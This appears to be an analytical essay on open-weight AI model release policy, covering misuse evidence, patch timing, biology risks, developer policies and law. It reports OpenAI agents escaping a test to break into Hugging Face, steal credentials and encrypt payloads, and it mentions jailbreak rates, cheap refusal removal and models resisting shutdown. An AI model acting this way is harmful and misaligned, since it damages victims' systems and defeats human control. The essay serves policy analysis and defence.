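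The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to identify a model from outside. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, it had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made the link public on 21 July. If the agents had been running on a criminal's server, probably nobody would have come forward to identify the model.

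I don't think the evidence supports a single conclusion about all crimes. People who make abuse imagery openly discuss avoiding cloud services. Scammers can get most of what they need from ChatGPT and may see no reason to switch to open-weight models. For hacking, the evidence is too thin to show whether attackers prefer hosted models or are hiding their use of open-weight ones.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

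OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers through the system that processes uploaded datasets. They collected passwords and access keys, then moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what the agents had touched, Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

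The team then ran GLM-5.2, quantized to Nvidia's four-bit format, on its own servers. AI agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis sent none of the credentials in the records outside the company.

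The later technical timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The attacking agents had encrypted their payloads (the code they sent to do the damage), and GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models helped decipher most of them.

This is strong evidence that an open-weight model can do demanding forensic work. How much time it saved is less certain, because "hours" instead of "days" is the company's own estimate and nobody did the same job by hand. The open-weight model also didn't stop the attack. According to noze, Hugging Face's systems had produced warning signs but didn't raise their priority or connect them during the attack.

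It is unclear whether the investigators needed open weights or just a model that wouldn't refuse. The Record reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a "trusted access program", which lets it use OpenAI's frontier models without the restrictive filters. If Hugging Face had already had that access, a closed model might have worked equally well, though the investigators would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. But a provider has to know and trust the customer before the emergency, which a large AI company can arrange more easily than a regional hospital.

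Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready. Medium-sized organisations may be able to afford this. One commenter on the disclosure wrote that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers, which would cost about $19,000.

There are few other measured examples of defence with open-weight models. The one defensive result of Epoch AI's experiment was that Mozilla repaired the undisclosed Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 had found. But a bank that uses a private model to check its code has little reason to tell anyone, so there may be many successes that haven't been reported.

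### Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fix

Supporters of open weights argue that a widely available model helps defenders more than attackers. In software, whether that is true depends on three tasks that take very different amounts of time.

A model helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it and often have documents that outsiders lack. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, because one usable flaw is enough for an attacker.

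Defenders, unlike attackers, have to fix the vulnerabilities that are found. A model can suggest a fix, but someone still has to check that it works and doesn't break something else. A company with paid staff may manage this in days, but a volunteer who maintains a popular library in the evenings could easily fall behind if dozens of model-generated reports start arriving each week.

Installing the fix is often the slowest step. After the July incident, JFrog released a new version of Artifactory, the program in which OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw. The release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). JFrog only had to repair its code once, but each company running its own copy remains unprotected until it installs the new version.

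A published fix can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed. Suppose that machines install a fix at a steady rate, after τ days on average, and that an attacker needs *a* days to turn the fix into an attack. The share of machines still exposed when the attack is ready is then

e^(−*a*/τ).

If machines take an average of 14 days to install a fix, an attacker who needs a month finds about 12% of them still exposed. If a model cuts the month to two days, the upper end of the range in Epoch's Firefox experiment, the share rises to 87%. To get it back to 12%, machines would have to install fixes fifteen times faster, in slightly less than a day on average. The month and the 14 days are illustrative, but with any starting figures, defenders have to speed up installation by the same factor as attackers speed up to keep the exposed share from rising.

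Some software can be updated quickly. Web browsers update themselves, and a cloud company can update all its servers in an afternoon. But hospitals run old equipment that staff can't restart at will, and many cheap devices never get updates. A powerful open-weight model is therefore most dangerous to organisations that update slowly, which are often least able to use the same model for defence.

In the long run, defenders have an advantage. Each repair removes a flaw permanently, and copying it to another million machines takes almost no effort. If models eventually find most serious flaws before software is released, attackers will have fewer to exploit. The danger is greatest before then, and publishing weights increases the number of people who can exploit the remaining flaws.

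Withholding weights may not give defenders much more time. On Risky Business' *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot* (2026), Tom Uren and James Wilson discussed a June warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They took the warning as a sign that the agencies recognize nobody can now limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, spending money on faster updates will probably protect more people than arguing over the next release.

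### Why biology may be different

Biology has equivalents of all three jobs, but people have to do much more of the work physically.

| Job | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness | A model reads and tests code | Scientists confirm ideas with experiments |
| Making a remedy | Programmers change the code and test it | Scientists develop a vaccine or drug and run clinical trials |
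| Delivering it | Machines download a copy | Factories make doses and health workers give them |
| Lasting effect | The flaw is gone from updated machines | Protection can fade, or fail against a new variant |

A better model could speed up vaccine design but do little to speed up trials, manufacturing or distribution. Defenders therefore gain less from it in biology than in software. This supports Amodei's worry that attackers would have the advantage in biology.

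Attackers also face physical obstacles. Most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at laboratory work with or without AI, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials without attracting attention. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance and regardless of who has the best model. The balance between attackers and defenders looks worse than in software mainly if models help trained people overcome the laboratory obstacles before such defences are common.

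Recorded misuse can't settle how risky open-weight models are. CBS News points out that Anthropic could see the worrying biological use it disclosed in 2026 partly because Claude is closed. Similar use of an open-weight model might go unseen. A single successful biological attack could also matter more than years without one, so a lack of recorded attacks is less reassuring for biology than for fraud.

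### What reporting would show

Police could learn a lot by recording which AI models, if any, are on the computers they already seize in fraud, hacking and abuse cases. An unmodified model is easy to identify because its files match the published ones exactly. Modified copies are harder to identify, and Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origins among the field's unsolved problems. Generated images sometimes carry a record of the model and adapters used to make them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, but offenders can remove it.

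Computers seized from convicted scammers would be a skewed sample, since police mostly catch careless criminals, but they would help to show whether scammers prefer closed services or whether their use of open-weight models goes undetected. If few of the computers held an open-weight model, the preference for closed services would look real. If many did, most of the misuse would be missing from today's reports.

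Companies that host open-weight models could publish how many accounts they close, for what kind of misuse and on which models. They may not currently know these figures. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five such companies and found none that described a mandatory filter on every request and answer. A common format would make their figures comparable with those of closed providers. One possible starting point is Anthropic's system, which sorts misuse by MITRE's list of attack techniques and scores each case on who the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm followed.

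Every count also needs a category for cases where investigators tried and failed to identify the model. Without one, readers will assume that the identified cases are typical. The Hugging Face break-in would have belonged in that category for about a week after the agents' last recorded action there.

Reports should also cover defence, including how many flaws organisations found, how many they fixed, how many of those fixes they installed, and how long each step took. Hugging Face could describe its investigation in such detail partly because it had kept good logs. If more victims did the same and recorded which closed models had refused to help, researchers could see how often defenders depend on having the weights.

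## Which conditions on release can work

Conditions on release work best before the weights are public. Before release, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the most dangerous version that others could make, and let defenders use the model first. Once people have copies, websites can make a dangerous version harder to find and hosting companies can refuse to run it, but neither measure stops someone who already has the files and suitable hardware from running it themselves.

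Developers have only begun to use these options. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was probably too short for most defenders to install any fixes it led to, and DeepSeek's new policy leaves the final judgement to DeepSeek.

### Before training

A model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse, and every copy of the model lacks the same information. UK AISI rates training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. The other is an audit with full access to the model, which measures the risk before developers decide whether to release it. The institute describes these ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

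Developers also choose which skills a model practises. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by giving it hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building attacks then grew more than Z.ai had intended. Moonshot later filtered such exercises out of K3.1 Pro's training. A rule against these exercises would have drawbacks, because defenders need models that can find flaws, and a rival that kept the exercises would have a better product to sell to security teams.

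A regulator who wants to set conditions this early has to know which training runs matter. The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a guide. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across a whole market or society, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that line. Training takes about six calculations per active weight per token, so the total is roughly

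6 × active weights × training tokens.

A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights would reach the 10²⁵ threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. One with GLM-5.3 Flash's 18 billion would need about 93 trillion. Anthropic used Flash to build an attack for $20.40, which suggests the threshold could miss models with worrying abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. The threshold does spare small developers, who train at a much smaller scale.

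### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. Subscribers and paying software developers could then use the model on Z.ai's servers while the weights were still unpublished.

This was a staged release, in which a developer gives access in steps. Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for access to their models most capable of hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it had released the weights.

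The delay gave partners time to find faults in the model's safeguards and to use the model to find software flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. Suppose a partner finds one on the first day, the software's maker publishes a fix five days later, and machines take 14 days on average to install it. If the weights come out two weeks after the first day, machines have had nine days to install the fix, and e^(−9/14), or 53%, of them are still exposed. With a six-week delay the share would be 7%, and with a three-month delay well under 1%. In practice, the longer delays would protect fewer machines than this, because some never get updates.

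Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash while still holding back the larger GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown that Flash is as good at hacking as the larger model, but attackers could get a new model from the same family without waiting two weeks.

Z.ai could show whether the two-week delay achieved anything by reporting how many flaws its partners found and how many had fixes before the weights came out. The next delay should be longer if partners found many flaws that nobody had time to fix, but there was less reason to wait if they found few.

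### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 makes a model's publication depend on how it compares with others. The company judges each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
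|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows, and records internally, a sufficient margin of safety |

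A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. For the test without guardrails, DeepSeek switches off the protections around its online service because people who download the model won't have them (Exame, 2026). That is a sensible minimum, but switching off filters alone is a weaker test than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI retrained the model to be harmful.

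If an L3 model doesn't have enough margin, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek can still sell access through its own service. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that an ethics committee of at least seven people, which may include outsiders, will enforce the policy, and that the company will review the policy at least once a year.

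The policy is a change of position for DeepSeek, which previously said it published all its model weights under the MIT licence. According to Russian retellings in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open. DeepSeek hasn't yet named any model it will withhold.

Because L1 is relative, it sets no fixed limit on danger. If a rival publishes a model that is very good at hacking, a DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at it falls into L1, however much damage it could do. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that withholding achieves little once a similar model is available. But the limit then rises with every release, as under any rule based only on marginal risk.

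The strictest rule may rarely apply. V4-Pro was months behind the leading models at release, and a model that far behind in every risk area would be L1 or L2. Outsiders also can't check a margin that DeepSeek records only internally. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

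### Release zones based on remaining risk

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, takes a less relative approach. It sorts models by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from modified copies that other people might make. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with proper documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

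To place a model in a zone, the developer considers what a well-resourced user could make it do, who might use it, where they might deploy it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model can therefore move between zones without changing. For example, faster software updates or better screening of DNA orders could make acceptable a model that would have been too dangerous a year earlier.

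How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This answers much of the objection about small developers, since few of them release models near the frontier.

The framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a pass mark on each of the four questions, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It is also voluntary, and Z.ai, which helped write it, appears in it as an example of good practice. DeepSeek's policy includes loss of human control, but the framework leaves it out because Concordia AI and Z.ai found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

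### What tests before publication miss

Very few developers test their models in a way that suits open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes standards of "proportional evaluation" for risks that tests designed for closed models miss. Only one family met standards PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

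Concordia AI and Z.ai, which cite this review, want developers to test open-weight models by simulating malicious fine-tuning, giving auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal states, and comparing the result with tools people already have. They also want new tests after any important change to the model's training, tools or release method.

Outside review can improve such tests. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's plan to test gpt-oss by retraining it for harm. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. For example, an early version of one biology test overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

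The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that required proof of safety would therefore block nearly every highly capable model, but blocking only the models that fail a test would let through dangers nobody had tested for.

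Zhang suggests that developers state before testing which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skills, money and time. A pass would then be easier to interpret, because a model might be acceptable if the worry is an amateur with a month but not if it is a funded team with a year.

Later modifications are a harder problem because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, nobody has to evaluate modified copies before people use them. Testing a maliciously retrained version before release helps developers anticipate some of those copies. But testers can only use the training methods available at the time, and the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add. Developers can leave a margin for such improvements, though nobody knows how large it should be.

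### Sites that host model files

Most people get model weights from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope. These sites can limit some downloads to approved accounts, require warnings and remove models that break their rules. Casper and colleagues agree that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. This matters most for harms that depend on convenience. Image models built to depict real people have been downloaded millions of times, and many of the people who downloaded them might not have looked for them elsewhere.

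The number of modified copies makes checking them difficult, but it may be possible. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Running automated tests on each for an hour, using one data-centre chip at $4 an hour, would cost about $600,000 in total. Larger models would need more chips, but a major platform could start with the most downloaded models. If the platform ran the tests itself, a student who uploaded an adapter would pay nothing.

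Tests like these would produce mistakes, and security researchers have good reasons to share models that fail them. Labels and restrictions can also get lost. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research showing that when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the original's use restrictions don't reliably carry over. Researchers can sometimes infer which base model a copy came from, or mark the weights so that copies are recognisable, but people can defeat both techniques with some effort. A determined group can also share files elsewhere.

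### Companies that run models or rent out computers

A company that runs open-weight models for customers can check accounts and filter requests much as a closed provider does, though RUSI's review suggests that few hosts now filter everything. Strict rules for hosts would stop some people who want to misuse a model like Kimi K3 and can't afford their own server.

Developers could make compliance with the rules cheaper for small hosts by publishing a filter with the weights, since a host that wants to comply would only have to leave it on. The rules would have to cover every host in a country, or customers would switch to a less strict host. Even then, some customers would use a foreign host.

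A company that rents out bare servers has less information to act on, because it usually can't see what a customer's model writes. Requiring it to monitor that output would remove the privacy that leads a hospital to rent a server instead of using a chatbot.

Neither kind of company can do anything about a model that someone runs at home, and small models keep catching up with older large ones. Controls on hosting are therefore most useful in the first year or two after a very large model comes out, while few people can run anything similar on their own hardware.

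### Conditions on users

Licences can forbid harmful uses, but a fraudster who is already breaking the law won't care about breaking a licence too. Licences mainly influence businesses, which have something to lose in court.

A stronger condition is to give weights only to approved people. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that developers might eventually have to limit some models to verified users and approved purposes. This works only as long as nobody leaks the files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of leaking or losing them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with 200. Restricted downloads therefore suit a small group of safety researchers much better than a whole country's hospitals.

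Encrypting weights so that they run only on authorised chips could reduce the danger of leaks. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider this promising, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. It would also let the developer cut users off, and many people want open weights precisely to avoid that.

### European law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer is exempt from some of them if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

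Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts use by larger customers doesn't qualify for the exemption. DeepSeek's MIT licence would probably qualify, but Moonshot's probably wouldn't, because it requires some large hosting businesses to get a separate agreement.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, address how much testing regulators can fairly demand. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, they propose a three-step test that weighs an evaluation's value against its burden, including computing, staff effort and any disruption to the product.

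Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider under the Act if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to train it on roughly 10 trillion more to reach the threshold. A hospital that fine-tunes it on ten million tokens uses a millionth of that amount, so it can adapt the model without taking on the model provider's duties.

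The same measure misses some dangerous changes, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice handle open weights. Incident reporting is a weak point because developers can't see most of what people do with downloaded copies.

### American and Chinese rules

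No federal law in the United States requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. A model with K3's active weights would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. The bipartisan proposals in Congress to license open releases haven't become law. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

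American officials are particularly worried about Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute reports that in a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in that test, so these faults don't come from open weights as such. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden fault in a model.

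American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that the companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Honest businesses would then have a better alternative to Chinese models, though a criminal could still choose whichever model was easiest to misuse.

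An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government also bans models that fail them, which would require a way to restrict access to the weights. A US ban could remove files from American sites and stop American companies from hosting the model. It would do much less about copies abroad or on private machines.

In China, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that this was the first version to warn that the most powerful models can get around safeguards and resist shutdown. Version 3.0 also recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 wasn't binding, but could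 foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulation.

Other Chinese rules have more force. Companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk projects need a government-led expert review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. DeepSeek's committee may therefore be partly a legal requirement. The proposed ban on exporting AI tools for certain attacks could matter even more if the government treated publishing weights online as an export. Another essay in Tech Policy Press points out that Xi Jinping has called for both open source and "security and controllability", so his speeches are consistent with either allowing or restricting the release of weights.

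### When a rival publishes anyway

Any condition that binds only one developer or country can fail if someone else publishes a similar model. Suppose three companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all three hold back is 51%, and with eight companies it falls to 17%.

However, companies don't decide independently. DeepSeek published its policy soon after three Chinese rivals had weakened their models' hacking abilities. Government pressure probably explains some of this, but these changes show that competitors can move in the same direction within months. Very few companies can build a model near the frontier, which also makes it easier to agree on common rules.

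A short delay in releasing the weights can be useful even if a rival doesn't delay too, as long as defenders use the time. Honest users lose little, since they can try the model through the developer's service in the meantime, although a hospital that can't send its records outside would have to wait. Permanent withholding hurts honest users much more, and it achieves little unless nearly everyone who could publish a similar model also withholds theirs.
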